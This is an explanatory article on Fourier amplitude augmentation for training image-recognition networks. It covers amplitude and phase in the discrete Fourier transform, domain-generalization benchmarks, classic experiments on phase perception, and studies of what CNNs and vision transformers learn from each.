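# Fourier amplitude augmentation: swapping, mixing and perturbing image spectra while keeping phase

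## How an image splits into amplitude and phase

Fourier amplitude augmentation is a family of methods for training image-recognition networks. Like other kinds of augmentation, such as cropping or mirroring, it adds altered copies of the training images. Each method rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, changes the strengths of the waves (their amplitudes) but keeps their positions (their phases), and turns the sum back into an image with its original label. For example, a photograph of a horse may take on the colours and contrast of another picture but is still labelled "horse". These methods are based on the view that the positions of the waves carry shape, while their strengths carry texture and style. Training this way is intended to help the network handle images unlike its training set, such as sketches or photographs taken in fog.

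### The transform

A greyscale image of height $H$ and width $W$ is a grid of numbers $x(h,w)$. The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform (DFT) turns it into a second grid of the same size, filled with complex numbers. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization*, define it by a sum over all pixels, which in compact notation is

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{h,w}x(h,w)\,e^{-j\theta},\qquad \theta=2\pi\left(\frac{uh}{H}+\frac{vw}{W}\right),\qquad j^2=-1.$$

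Each entry $(u,v)$ corresponds to a wave pattern of parallel light and dark stripes that repeat $u$ times down the image and $v$ times across it. Since $e^{-j\theta}=\cos\theta-j\sin\theta$, the formula multiplies the image by a cosine version and a sine version of the stripes, sums each product over all pixels, and stores the two totals as a real part $R$ and an imaginary part $I$.

A complex number is a point in the plane, with a distance from the origin and an angle. The distance is the amplitude and the angle is the phase:

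$$\mathcal{A}=\sqrt{R^2+I^2},\qquad \mathcal{P}=\arctan\left(\frac{I}{R}\right).$$

(A plain arctangent cannot tell a point from its mirror image through the origin, so programs use a version that takes the signs of $R$ and $I$ separately.) The inverse DFT adds the waves back together and returns the original image exactly:

$$x(h,w)=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}F(u,v)\,e^{+j\theta}.$$

The placement of the factor $1/HW$ follows the NumPy library's default. Other software puts it elsewhere, which rescales every amplitude but does not affect a swap if both images go through the same code.

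Because pixel values are real numbers, the entries come in pairs. The entry at $(-u,-v)$ has the same amplitude as the one at $(u,v)$ and the opposite phase, and the two add up to one wave, $\frac{2\mathcal{A}}{HW}\cos(\theta+\mathcal{P})$. Amplitude sets the height of the wave's stripes, and phase shifts them sideways. A method that edits amplitudes has to give both members of a pair the same new value, or the rebuilt grid will contain complex values. Amplitudes copied from another real-valued image already match within each pair.

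Low frequencies are the entries whose waves repeat only a few times across the image. They describe broad gradations, such as a bright sky over a dark road, while high frequencies describe edges and fine grain. In the raw output, the low frequencies are in the four corners of the grid because indices past the halfway point represent negative frequencies. Programs usually shift the zero frequency to the centre. The "low-frequency window" in later methods is a rectangle around that centre, and a parameter β sets its size relative to the image.

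At $(0,0)$ the exponential equals 1 everywhere, so the zero-frequency term is the sum of all pixel values. Dividing it by the number of pixels gives the mean brightness. Adding a constant to every pixel changes only this term. Stretching the contrast around the mean multiplies all the other amplitudes by the same factor. Neither operation changes the phase as long as the sum stays positive, so adjusting brightness or contrast is a crude form of amplitude augmentation.

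### Four pixels by hand

A row of four pixels is enough to show a swap, and its transform is easy to compute by hand because the exponential takes only the values $1$, $-j$, $-1$ and $j$. Row a is [0, 4, 0, 0], one bright pixel on black, and row b is [3, 2, 1, 2], whose brightness varies gradually. Their transforms are $4,-4j,-4,4j$ and $8,2,0,2$.

| Frequency | Amplitude of a | Phase of a | Amplitude of b | Phase of b | Amplitude of b with phase of a |
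|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0° | 8 | 0° | $8$ |
| 1 | 4 | −90° | 2 | 0° | $-2j$ |
| 2 | 4 | 180° | 0 | undefined | $0$ |
| 3 | 4 | 90° | 2 | 0° | $2j$ |

The inverse DFT of the last column is [2, 3, 2, 1]. Its peak is on the second pixel, as in a, and its mean brightness and smoothness come from b.

Writing the rows as waves, with the pixels numbered $m=0,1,2,3$, shows why. Row b is $2+\cos(90°m)$. Row a is $1+2\cos(90°m-90°)+\cos(180°m+180°)$. Both of its waves crest at $m=1$, and together they cancel the constant at every other pixel. The swapped row is $2+\cos(90°m-90°)$, which gives b's only wave the phase of the matching wave in a.

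Replacing only the zero-frequency amplitude of a, 4, with b's 8 gives [1, 5, 1, 1], which is a with every pixel one unit brighter. Averaging all of a's amplitudes equally with b's gives [1, 3.5, 1, 0.5], exactly midway between a and the fully swapped row, because the pixels depend linearly on the amplitudes when the phase is fixed. This example is a favorable case, since a row with one peak has very little shape to lose.

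### From four pixels to photographs

A colour image has red, green and blue channels, and Xu and colleagues transform each one separately. Swapping the zero-frequency terms in all three therefore gives the image the average colour of the donor, the picture that supplies the amplitudes. For example, a daylight scene can take on the orange cast of a sunset.

The two images must have the same height and width, because a swap pairs entry $(u,v)$ of one grid with entry $(u,v)$ of the other. Image sizes in raw datasets can vary widely. In *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues (2017) list sizes from 18×18 to 6500×4900 pixels for Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects. In *FDA*, which brought low-frequency swapping to street scenes, Yang and Soatto (2020) shrink video-game frames from 1914×1052 to 1280×720 pixels, take random 1024×512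 crops, and resize real photographs to match. Resizing also alters the spectrum. A tiny image enlarged to full size has almost nothing in its high frequencies, so swapping in its whole amplitude spectrum would blur the other image.

The image borders also affect the spectrum. Each wave in the DFT fits a whole number of times into the frame, so the DFT is equivalent to a transform of endless copies of the image laid side by side. Where the left edge does not match the right, or the top does not match the bottom, the tiling has a jump. *Periodic plus smooth image decomposition* (Moisan, 2011) shows that these jumps produce a cross of strong entries along the axes of the spectrum, and that the cross disturbs both phase and amplitude. A landscape with bright sky above dark ground has a large jump between top and bottom, and an amplitude swap transfers part of the resulting cross to the other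 image.

Mirroring the image before the transform removes the jumps at its borders, but it also reduces the phase to two possible values (apart from a fixed shift), which makes it useless for a method that relies on phase. Moisan instead subtracts a smooth image that contains the jumps, which requires one additional DFT. The formulas in Yang and Soatto and in Xu and colleagues use the DFT without correcting for the jumps.

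Finally, rebuilt pixels can fall outside the valid range, which is usually 0 to 255 for stored images. If 4 were pure white in the example above, the 5 in the row [1, 5, 1, 1] would be too high. Clipping it gives [1, 4, 1, 1], which sums to 7 instead of the 8 that came from b. A clipped image therefore has only approximately the intended amplitudes, and in a more detailed image the phase shifts a little too.

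For an $N\times N$ image, the fast Fourier transform reduces the work from the order of $N^3$ operations to $N^2\log N$, so a training program has time to do a new amplitude swap each time it loads an image.

### Tasks, benchmarks and scores

A domain is a set of images that share a source or a look, such as photographs, sketches or one hospital's scans. Domain shift is a difference between the distribution of images and labels in a network's training set and the distribution it is used on, and it usually lowers accuracy. In domain adaptation, the trainer has labelled images from a source domain and unlabelled images from the known target domain, while in domain generalization the trainer has no target images. Only domain adaptation therefore lets a method copy amplitudes from the target. In *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) defend domain generalization,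 the harder setting, by arguing that some domains, such as sketches, have too few images for anyone to collect a proper target set.

The usual test for domain generalization is leave-one-domain-out: train on every domain but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until each domain has had its turn. Xu and colleagues also select their final model on validation images from the source domains only, so that the held-out domain has no influence before the test. Two benchmarks recur:

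- PACS, which Li, Yang and colleagues introduced, has 9,991 images of seven classes in four domains (photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch).
- Office-Home has about 15,500 images of 65 categories, also in four domains (art, clipart, product and real-world pictures). Xu and colleagues consider its domain shift much smaller than that of PACS.

The standard case for domain adaptation is GTA5 to Cityscapes. The task is semantic segmentation, assigning a class such as road or pedestrian to every pixel. Labelling pixels by hand is slow, so *Playing for Data* (2016) provided pixel labels for about 25,000 frames of the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Yang and Soatto train on 24,966 of these labelled frames and 2,975 unlabelled photographs from Cityscapes, a dataset of real street scenes. They test on 500 other Cityscapes photographs, using the 19 classes the two datasets share.

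The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of pixels correctly labeled as that class by the number that belong to the class or were labeled as it, then averages the results over all classes. Suppose 100 pixels show a bus and the network labels 80 pixels as bus, 60 of them correctly. The union is 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels, so the score for the bus class is 60/120 = 0.5.

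Common corruptions are synthetic degradations such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 of them, at five severities each, to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large object-recognition dataset. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, a set of very small images in ten classes. To keep hard corruptions from dominating the average, they divide a network's error $E$ on each corruption $c$, summed over severities $s$, by that of the older network AlexNet:

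$$CE_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the mean of the 15 values, written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by construction. ResNet-50, a standard network in this literature, scored 76.7 in the original paper. Part of any such gain can come from fewer mistakes on clean images. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only the extra errors that corruption causes, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNets. They ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions but allow training on other distortions.

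ImageNet-C is now a less useful test for models trained on web data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that training sets gathered from the web already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, and they found recent models bunched near a plateau on a 16-class version of the benchmark. A high score from such a model may mean only that it has seen this kind of damage before. ImageNet-C remains a reasonable test for networks trained only on clean ImageNet photographs.

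An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a model misclassifies it. The limit might be that no pixel value changes by more than a few brightness levels. In an adversarial test, an attacker computes the worst permitted change for a particular model, and the test measures the model's performance under that change. Corruption benchmarks measure average performance under damage chosen without regard to the model, so a model that does well on them may still do badly on adversarial tests.

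Amplitude methods differ mainly in where the new amplitudes come from (the target domain, another training image, or random numbers), which frequencies they change, and how far they move the old values towards the new. Most choose at random, while some use an optimizer to search for the amplitudes on which the network performs worst.

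## What phase and amplitude preserve for a human viewer

All of these methods keep the original label, which is right only if the altered picture still shows the same thing. The evidence usually cited for this is old. For example, *Domain-invariant Feature Exploration for Domain Generalization* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites two Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) papers from 1979 and 1981 and a 2007 paper by Hansen and Hess as evidence that phase holds most of a signal's meaning. The MIT experiments support this for ordinary photographs and whole sentences of speech, but the MIT researchers also described exceptions, and vision scientists have since found more.

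### The original demonstrations

Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979), in *Phase in Speech and Pictures*, took the Fourier transform of a photograph, set every amplitude to 1 and transformed it back. Many features of the photograph were still recognisable in this phase-only image, which looked like the original with its broad gradations filtered out and noise added. Keeping the amplitudes and setting every phase to zero instead makes all the waves crest at the same point, producing a small bright patch on a dark background that does not resemble the photograph.

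They did the same with a recording of the sentence "Line up at the screen door". The phase-only version was noisy and short of low frequencies but fully intelligible, while the amplitude-only version sounded speech-like but had no intelligible words.

Two years later, Oppenheim and Lim (1981), in *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, exchanged the amplitudes of two pictures. Each hybrid looked more like the picture that supplied its phase, and the same exchange between two spoken sentences gave a similar result. They also combined one picture's phase with the average amplitudes of five unrelated pictures, and the result looked more natural than one made with a constant amplitude.

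Crystallographers had noticed the effect earlier. X-ray diffraction measures the amplitudes of a crystal's Fourier transform but not the phases. To check a proposed structure, a crystallographer calculates the phases it implies, combines them with the measured amplitudes, and looks for peaks of electron density where the atoms should be. In 1961 Srinivasan tested how much the amplitudes contribute to the result. Oppenheim and Lim reproduce his results for L-tyrosine hydrochloride, with the correct phases and three kinds of wrong amplitude: a constant that tapers off at high frequencies, a random shuffle of the true values, and the values of a different crystal. The peaks still fell mostly on the atoms of the structure that supplied the phases. This weakens the check, because the phases come from the proposed structure.

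In these demonstrations, the researchers judged the pictures by eye. Wichmann, Braun and Gegenfurtner (2006), in *Phase noise and the classification of natural images*, also offer an explanation of the exchanged pictures that gives phase a smaller role. In most natural photographs, amplitude falls roughly in inverse proportion to frequency, so swapping the amplitudes of two photographs replaces them with rather similar ones. This must be part of the explanation but not all of it, because the main features also survived with constant and shuffled amplitudes, which are nothing like the originals.

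Oppenheim and Lim also report attempts to measure the relative importance of phase and amplitude. For random signals, one analysis found that phase needs about two more bits per value than amplitude, or four times as many quantization levels, for the same overall error. Another found a difference of 1.37 bits. Phase matters more by this measure, but amplitude is far from negligible.

### Why phase carries position and edges

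Moving a whole picture down by $a$ pixels and right by $b$ pixels changes its transform in a simple way, which Gladilin and Eils (2015), in *On the role of spatial phase and phase correlation in vision*, use to detect motion:

$$F(u,v)\;\longrightarrow\;F(u,v)\,e^{-j2\pi\left(\frac{ua}{H}+\frac{vb}{W}\right)}.$$

The exponential has magnitude 1, so shifting the image changes only the phases and leaves every amplitude the same, provided that pixels leaving the frame on one side re-enter on the other. The row [0, 4, 0, 0] from the four-pixel example has amplitude 4 at every frequency, and so does any other row with one pixel of brightness 4 on black, so these rows differ only in phase.

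Moving an object changes only the phase if the object is on a black background, though people often leave out that condition. If a horse moves across a still field, the transform is the sum of a part for the horse and a part for the field. The motion rotates the horse's complex numbers but not the field's, so the amplitude of the sum generally changes too.

Edges depend on phase because a sharp edge forms where waves of many frequencies rise together. Shifting each wave by a different random amount spreads the edge into ripples, even though every wave keeps its amplitude.

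A phase-only image also emphasises edges, because setting all amplitudes to 1 is the same as multiplying the spectrum by the filter $1/\mathcal{A}(u,v)$, which signal engineers call whitening. If a photograph's amplitudes are exactly inversely proportional to frequency, a wave that repeats 100 times across the frame starts with a hundredth of the amplitude of a wave that repeats once, and whitening makes the two equal. The photograph then resembles a sketch, because lines and edges, which depend on high frequencies, stand out while smooth shading almost disappears.

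Oppenheim and colleagues did not consider whitening a complete explanation. The filter is computed from each picture's own amplitudes, so it differs between pictures, and flattening those amplitudes can remove what matters. They gave several examples.

If an image's phases are all zero, setting every amplitude to 1 turns it into a single bright point, whatever it showed before. For example, the row [3, 2, 1, 2] from the four-pixel example becomes [1, 0, 0, 0] when every amplitude is set to 1 and every phase to 0, so its gentle gradient is lost. The same can happen to speech. If a recording joins a sentence to its own reversal, with a click between them strong enough to make the transform positive, the phase-only version contains only the click.

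Setting the amplitudes to a constant also makes a steady vowel lose its character, because it flattens the peaks in the amplitude spectrum that distinguish one vowel from another. These peaks come from resonances called formants.

The importance of phase also depends on the length of the signal being transformed. The intelligible phase-only sentence came from one transform of the entire sentence. When engineers synthesise speech from short segments, the correct amplitudes with zero phase give highly intelligible speech, while the correct phases with constant amplitude give almost unintelligible speech. A short window fixes roughly when a sound occurs, so the phase contributes less.

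From these cases, Oppenheim and colleagues proposed that a phase-only signal remains intelligible if the original signal's amplitude spectrum is "sufficiently smooth", with no tall, narrow peaks. They conjectured that a short autocorrelation helps to make the spectrum smooth. A signal has a short autocorrelation if it stops resembling a shifted copy of itself after a small shift. Most photographs of scenes have fairly smooth spectra, but a picture of a chain-link fence does not.

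### When phase alone fixes the signal

Many signals can share one phase spectrum. For instance, a symmetric blur can leave all the phases of a picture unchanged. Hayes, Lim and Oppenheim (1980), in *Signal Reconstruction from Phase*, worked out when the phase does determine a signal up to its overall scale. For a row of $N$ pixels with nothing outside it, this holds when the row contains no symmetric component, such as that blur. Formally, the polynomial $\sum_n x(n)z^{-n}$ may have no zeros on the unit circle and no two zeros that are reciprocals of each other.

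The reconstruction is a matter of linear equations. Rotating the transform at frequency $\omega$ back by its own phase $\mathcal{P}(\omega)$ leaves a real number, so the imaginary part must vanish:

$$\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x(n)\,\sin\big(\omega n+\mathcal{P}(\omega)\big)=0.$$

Each known phase gives one equation in the pixel values. Phases at $N-1$ different frequencies between 0 and $\pi$ give $N-1$ equations, enough to determine everything except the scale. The scale remains unknown because doubling every pixel value leaves the equations satisfied.

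An amplitude swap can still produce a different picture with the same phase because it keeps too few phases to determine the image. The entries of the DFT come in pairs, so a row of $N$ pixels has only about $N/2$ independent phases. For the row [0, 4, 0, 0], these phases give a single equation, that the first and third pixels are equal, and a few inequalities. All the altered versions in the four-pixel example ([2, 3, 2, 1], [1, 5, 1, 1] and [1, 3.5, 1, 0.5]) satisfy this equation.

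For images, the corresponding result in Oppenheim and Lim requires the phases of a DFT with twice the image's height and width, which in practice means padding the image with zeros before the transform. Swapping amplitudes at the image's original size preserves the phases of the original-size DFT but changes some of the additional phases in the larger one.

Oppenheim and Lim used the larger set of phases to rebuild a 128×128 photograph. They started from constant amplitudes, then alternated between restoring the known phases and resetting the border to zero. After 50 rounds, they could not tell the result from the original. They warned that such methods tend to be sensitive to phase errors.

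Hayes and colleagues found that most finite signals of practical interest meet the conditions for recovery from phase, but very few meet their conditions for recovery from amplitude. Amplitude can still be used for recovery. Fienup published a method for reconstructing images from amplitude alone in 1978, and the iterative method of Hayes and colleagues resembles it but uses different constraints.

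### What amplitude holds

The square of the amplitude spectrum is the transform of the image's autocorrelation. For each displacement $(a,b)$, the autocorrelation multiplies the image by a shifted copy of itself and adds up the products, with pixels wrapping around at the borders:

$$r(a,b)=\sum_{h,w}x(h,w)\,x(h+a,w+b),$$

$$\mathcal{A}(u,v)^2=\sum_{a,b}r(a,b)\,e^{-j2\pi\left(\frac{ua}{H}+\frac{vb}{W}\right)}.$$

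The row [3, 2, 1, 2] has the autocorrelation [18, 16, 14, 16], whose transform is 64, 4, 0 and 4. These are the squares of the row's amplitudes, 8, 2, 0 and 2.

An image's amplitudes are equivalent to a table of how well the image matches itself at every displacement. A picture of upright railings matches itself under any small vertical shift and under a horizontal shift equal to the spacing between railings, so the amplitudes contain the dominant orientation and the spacing, but not the position of any particular railing.

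The amplitude spectrum can reveal a good deal about a scene, because forests, streets and coastlines differ in their typical orientations and in how much fine detail they contain. Loschky and Larson (2008), in *Localized information is necessary for scene categorization*, describe a computer model by Oliva and Torralba that sorted images into eight scene categories with 86% accuracy from amplitude information without positions, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Adding positions raised accuracy only to 92%. A method that replaces the amplitudes of a coast image and keeps the label "coast" therefore discards useful evidence for the label, whether or not people rely on it.

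Repetitive patterns are a more direct counterexample to the idea that phase carries structure. In *Different symmetries, different mechanisms*, Jennings, Tseng and colleagues (2022) made patterns from small blobs and swapped their amplitude spectra with those of random blob patterns. Mirror and rotational symmetry stayed with the phase, as did the structure of a pattern made of two identical patches side by side. With three or four repeats, the structure became easier to see in the image that had received the pattern's amplitudes, and for a perfectly regular grid the amplitude spectrum carried the structure.

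Jennings and colleagues also asked people to find a symmetric patch among up to 15 random ones. Each additional patch lengthened the search for a mirror-symmetric patch by roughly 0.04 seconds, but the number of patches hardly affected the time to find a regular grid. The ten viewers in the grid test were right 98% of the time. The researchers infer that people detect regularity from the pattern of energy across frequencies, which is amplitude information, and mirror symmetry from the relative positions of the blobs.

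A whole-spectrum swap with a strongly patterned donor can destroy the shape it is supposed to preserve. This follows from the same arithmetic as the grid result. Suppose the amplitudes come from a picture of a tiled floor whose pattern repeats exactly eight times across the frame. Its amplitude is zero at every horizontal frequency that isn't a multiple of eight. Any picture with those amplitudes also repeats eight times across the frame, whatever its phase, so a photograph of one dog turns into eight identical strips. Real floors repeat less exactly, and swaps limited to low frequencies may miss the repetition.

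Lu and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in motion-sensor recordings of two people walking. As the premise predicts, the two recordings had similar phases but very different amplitudes. But when the researchers rebuilt the recordings from phase without each walker's own amplitudes, some of the periodicity of walking disappeared. This is one reason they combine phase features with another kind of feature.

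Texture depends on phase as well as amplitude. Gravel and cracked paint, for example, have sharp edges, which need aligned phases. In *The effects of display time and eccentricity on the detection of amplitude and phase degradations in textured stimuli*, observers viewed synthetic images of textured surfaces and could detect damage to either the amplitude or the phase spectrum with above-chance accuracy once the display lasted more than 80 milliseconds.

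The idea that phase carries shape and amplitude carries style is an approximation that works well for photographs of objects and scenes with smooth spectra. It becomes less accurate as the image becomes more repetitive. Amplitude also captures some aspects of style, such as colour balance, contrast and coarse texture, better than others, such as brushstrokes or brickwork.

### Experiments with viewers

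People do not need the phase to be exact. Piotrowski and Campbell (1982), in *A demonstration of the visual importance and flexibility of spatial-frequency amplitude and phase*, altered the spectra of common objects, including by rounding the phases to a few permitted values. They found that recognition needs very few phase relationships, although some particular relationships can prevent it completely. Thomson, Foster and Summers (2000), in *Human sensitivity to phase perturbations in natural images*, found that the tolerance depends on the picture. They blended the centre of an altered image into the surround of the original. The same moderate amount of random phase change made the centre stand out in one photograph but was not noticeable in another.

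Wichmann and colleagues measured viewers' tolerance for phase changes with a recognition task. Viewers saw two photographs side by side for 50 milliseconds and chose the one with an animal in it. Random shifts had altered the photographs' phases but not their amplitudes. Thirteen people did the task in colour and thirteen in black and white. They were nearly always right with shifts of up to 90° in either direction, and right about 75% of the time with shifts of up to 120°, where guessing would give 50%. Lowering the contrast by what should have been an equivalent amount reduced accuracy less, so lost contrast alone did not explain the errors viewers made when phase shifts broke up the edges.

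These experiments leave the amplitudes in place. In *The role of low-level image features in the affective categorization of rapidly presented scenes*, Rhodes, Ríos and colleagues (2019) instead swapped whole amplitude spectra, much as some augmentation methods do, and tested whether people could still tell unpleasant pictures from neutral ones. They used 320 photographs: 80 of mutilation, 80 of disgusting things, and a separate set of 80 neutral scenes for each category. They converted them all to greyscale and matched their brightness and contrast.

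The researchers first trained a classifier to separate the categories from amplitude alone, using 80 numbers per picture (20 frequencies in each of four orientations). It reached 74.95% accuracy for mutilation against neutral and 70.36% for disgust against neutral, where chance was 50%, so the amplitudes contained information about the category. The researchers chose the classifier's settings on the same pictures they reported results for, which may have raised the figures slightly, though a broad range of settings gave similar results.

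The analysis included 90 people in three groups. One group saw intact photographs, the second saw photographs with amplitudes from a different picture of the same category (such as one mutilation scene with the amplitudes of another), and the third saw photographs with amplitudes from the opposite category. Each picture appeared for 33 milliseconds, followed immediately by a synthetic texture that cut short further processing. The viewer then chose "aversive" or "neutral", and Rhodes and colleagues scored the answers against the category of the picture that had supplied the phase.

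Both groups that saw swapped pictures did far worse than the group that saw intact ones. If people relied on amplitude for its own sake, swaps within a category should have been nearly harmless. For mutilation scenes, the two swap groups did not differ significantly, although only the within-category group did better than chance. Rhodes and colleagues conclude that amplitude matters mainly through its interaction with phase. Edges need the right strengths as well as the right alignment, and another image's amplitude spectrum makes the picture look cloudy. Their measure of edge quality fell by about the same amount in both kinds of swap.

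The results for disgust pictures complicate this conclusion. The within-category group clearly did better than the between-category group, which scored below chance and tended to name the category of the picture that had supplied the amplitudes. Rhodes and colleagues give amplitude a "residual role", which seems a little weak given that amplitude outweighed phase here, at least for one category at a very short exposure.

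In a separate task, the same people rated how pleasant each picture was. The pictures again appeared for 33 milliseconds, but this time no texture followed them. On a nine-point scale where low numbers are unpleasant, intact mutilation scenes averaged 2.08. They averaged 3.64 with amplitudes from the same category and 3.79 with amplitudes from the opposite category, while neutral pictures stayed close to 5. The viewers had seen the pictures before, which may have helped. Even so, they still responded to the content of the picture that supplied the phase after both kinds of swap, though less strongly. The source of the new amplitudes made no reliable difference to how unpleasant the mutilation and disgust scenes seemed.

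## What trained networks take from phase and amplitude

Papers on amplitude augmentation often merge three claims: that trained networks rely too much on amplitude, that phase alone is enough to recognise an object, and that phase is stable across domains. Xu and colleagues, for example, assume both that phase holds an image's meaning and that domain shift hardly affects it. Each claim could be true without the others. A network might rely on amplitude even when phase is enough, and phase might be enough within each domain but differ between domains. Experiments on human viewers cannot settle these claims, because a network learns whatever separates the classes in its training set.

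### Networks shown swapped spectra

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Amplitude-Phase Recombination*, argue that networks rely on amplitude. They combined the phase of a revolver photograph with the amplitude of a jigsaw puzzle. People can still make out the revolver, but a convolutional neural network (CNN), which scans an image with small learned filters, classified the picture as a jigsaw puzzle. They also show four pairs of small images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, in which exchanging the amplitudes also exchanged the CNN's labels. The CNN had learned only the CIFAR-10 classes, so it had no correct label for the house numbers, but it labelled them with high confidence.

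Chen and colleagues picked these images by hand, so the images show that a network can follow amplitude but not how often it does. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022) measured this in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*. They swapped spectra between all possible pairs of images in a test set and recorded which class each network chose. ResNet-50, a CNN, chose the class of the phase donor for 2.04% of the hybrids, the class of the amplitude donor for 0.11% and another class for 97.85%. ViT-B is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. It chose the phase donor's class for 33.92% of the hybrids, the amplitude donor's for 0.26% and another class for 65.82%.

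The revolver is therefore a rare case, at least for ResNet-50, which predicted the amplitude donor's class for about one in 900 hybrids. Such cases should be easier to find in CIFAR-10. That dataset has only ten classes, so a network that cannot recognize a hybrid will still predict the amplitude donor's class fairly often by chance.

The 97.85% also indicates that ResNet-50 needs roughly the right amplitudes to recognise anything, even though it almost never takes the class from them. This is evidence against the view that it recognises objects from phase. The result supports a weaker version of the reliance claim, that networks are sensitive to changes in amplitude, which is enough to motivate amplitude augmentation. The gap between the two networks is harder to interpret, because ViT-B was also trained on a larger version of ImageNet.

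Kim, Kim and Lee also shrank either all of an image's amplitudes or all of its phases, in steps of 10% up to 100%, and found that both networks tolerated the loss of amplitude better. With the amplitudes reduced by 90%, ViT-B was still right 85.6% of the time. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because multiplying every amplitude by 0.1 multiplies every pixel by 0.1, which only darkens the image. Shrinking the phases moves the waves relative to each other and breaks up the picture.

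### A grid of filtered spectra

In a more systematic experiment, Chen and colleagues made four versions each of the amplitude and phase spectra of CIFAR-10 images (complete, low frequencies only, intermediate only and high only), replacing any value a filter removed with 1. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on each of the 16 combinations. Accuracy was better when the amplitude and phase came from the same band, so the networks could use both. Accuracy also varied over a wider range when amplitude was missing than when phase was missing, so Chen and colleagues infer that CNNs rely more on amplitude.

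I̶t is doubtful that the ranges can show this.

Each network trained on its own kind of altered image, so the grid measures how much usable information each combination contains, not which part a network uses when it has trained on ordinary images and has both. A range depends only on the best and worst cells, which depend on where the filters cut.

The replacement value also adds a bias. Low-frequency amplitudes in a photograph are usually far larger than 1, so setting them to 1 nearly erases those waves and the phase information they carry. Removing the phase, by contrast, leaves the waves at full strength but in the wrong places. The phase information lost when amplitude is removed could produce the wider range by itself. Chen and colleagues call the reliance claim an assumption, which seems accurate.

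Some researchers argue that corruptions such as noise mislead CNNs because they disturb high-frequency amplitudes and hardly change phase. But random noise does change phase. When the noise added to an entry of the spectrum is stronger than the entry itself, the phase of the sum is close to random. This happens mostly at high frequencies, where photographs have little energy.

### Amplitude first, phase later

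The order in which networks learn is better evidence of what they rely on. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a small two-layer network to tell cotton from lace in 16×16-pixel patches. During training they tested it on ordinary patches and on patches whose phases had been exchanged between the two classes. At first the network did about equally well on both, so it was using only amplitude. Later it did less well on the exchanged patches than on the ordinary ones, so it had begun to use phase. Fabrics are a favourable case for amplitude because a weave is repetitive, but the order fits a broader pattern. Networks tend to learn pairwise correlations between pixels, which the amplitude spectrum summarises, before more complicated ones.

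Amplitude also helped the network learn phase. Ricci and colleagues trained on two altered versions of the data in which only phase could distinguish the classes, one with every amplitude set to 1 and one with the lace patches given the amplitudes of cotton patches. Learning began much later with the flat amplitudes. Flat amplitudes also delayed learning in a ResNet-18 trained on ten broad ImageNet classes, while giving every image the average amplitudes sped it up.

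Their theory offers an explanation. They prove that, for artificial data with $N$ pixels and a flat spectrum, a single neuron needs on the order of $N^3$ examples to find a signal that exists only in the phase, so doubling the pixels requires about eight times as many examples. They conjecture that the number grows only slightly faster than $N$ if the amplitudes fall with frequency, as they do in photographs, and the signal is in one of the stronger waves. The strong waves confine the search to a few directions. Swapping amplitudes between two photographs preserves this advantage, but training on phase-only images removes it.

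### Texture bias and its re-examination

Chen and colleagues present reliance on amplitude as an explanation of "texture bias". In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, to make images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a bear with the texture of a clock. CNNs trained on ImageNet tended to choose the texture's class, while people chose the shape's. Many researchers have since used this cue-conflict test.

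Texture in this test is not the same thing as the amplitude spectrum. Style transfer describes texture with a Gram matrix, which records how strongly the outputs of a network's filters (its feature maps) occur together. Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Style Spectroscope*, rewrite the matrix entry for two feature maps $c_1$ and $c_2$ in terms of their Fourier transforms:

$$G_{c_1c_2}=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}\mathcal{A}_{c_1}(u,v)\,\mathcal{A}_{c_2}(u,v)\cos\big(\mathcal{P}_{c_1}(u,v)-\mathcal{P}_{c_2}(u,v)\big).$$

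When $c_1=c_2$, the cosine is 1 and the entry depends only on amplitude. Every other entry also depends on phase differences between feature maps. The amplitudes are those of the feature maps, not the image, so a CNN could classify a cue-conflict image by its texture without relying on the image's amplitude spectrum.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe problems with the test itself in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. Its score is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers, so a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores the same as one that gets 80% and 20%. The usual procedure also ignores every label outside a short list. When Kim, Lee and colleagues allowed all the labels, CNNs gave the shape's class for an average of 4% of the images and the texture's class for 21%. About three quarters of the answers were neither,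 much as with swapped spectra. People also agreed little about the textures, scoring only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of feature at a time instead of setting two against each other. They disrupted global shape by cutting images into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces, disrupted local shape by doing the same with a 6×6 grid, reduced texture by smoothing with an edge-preserving filter, and removed colour by converting the images to grey. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories. The table gives accuracy after each change as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

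| Viewer or network | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
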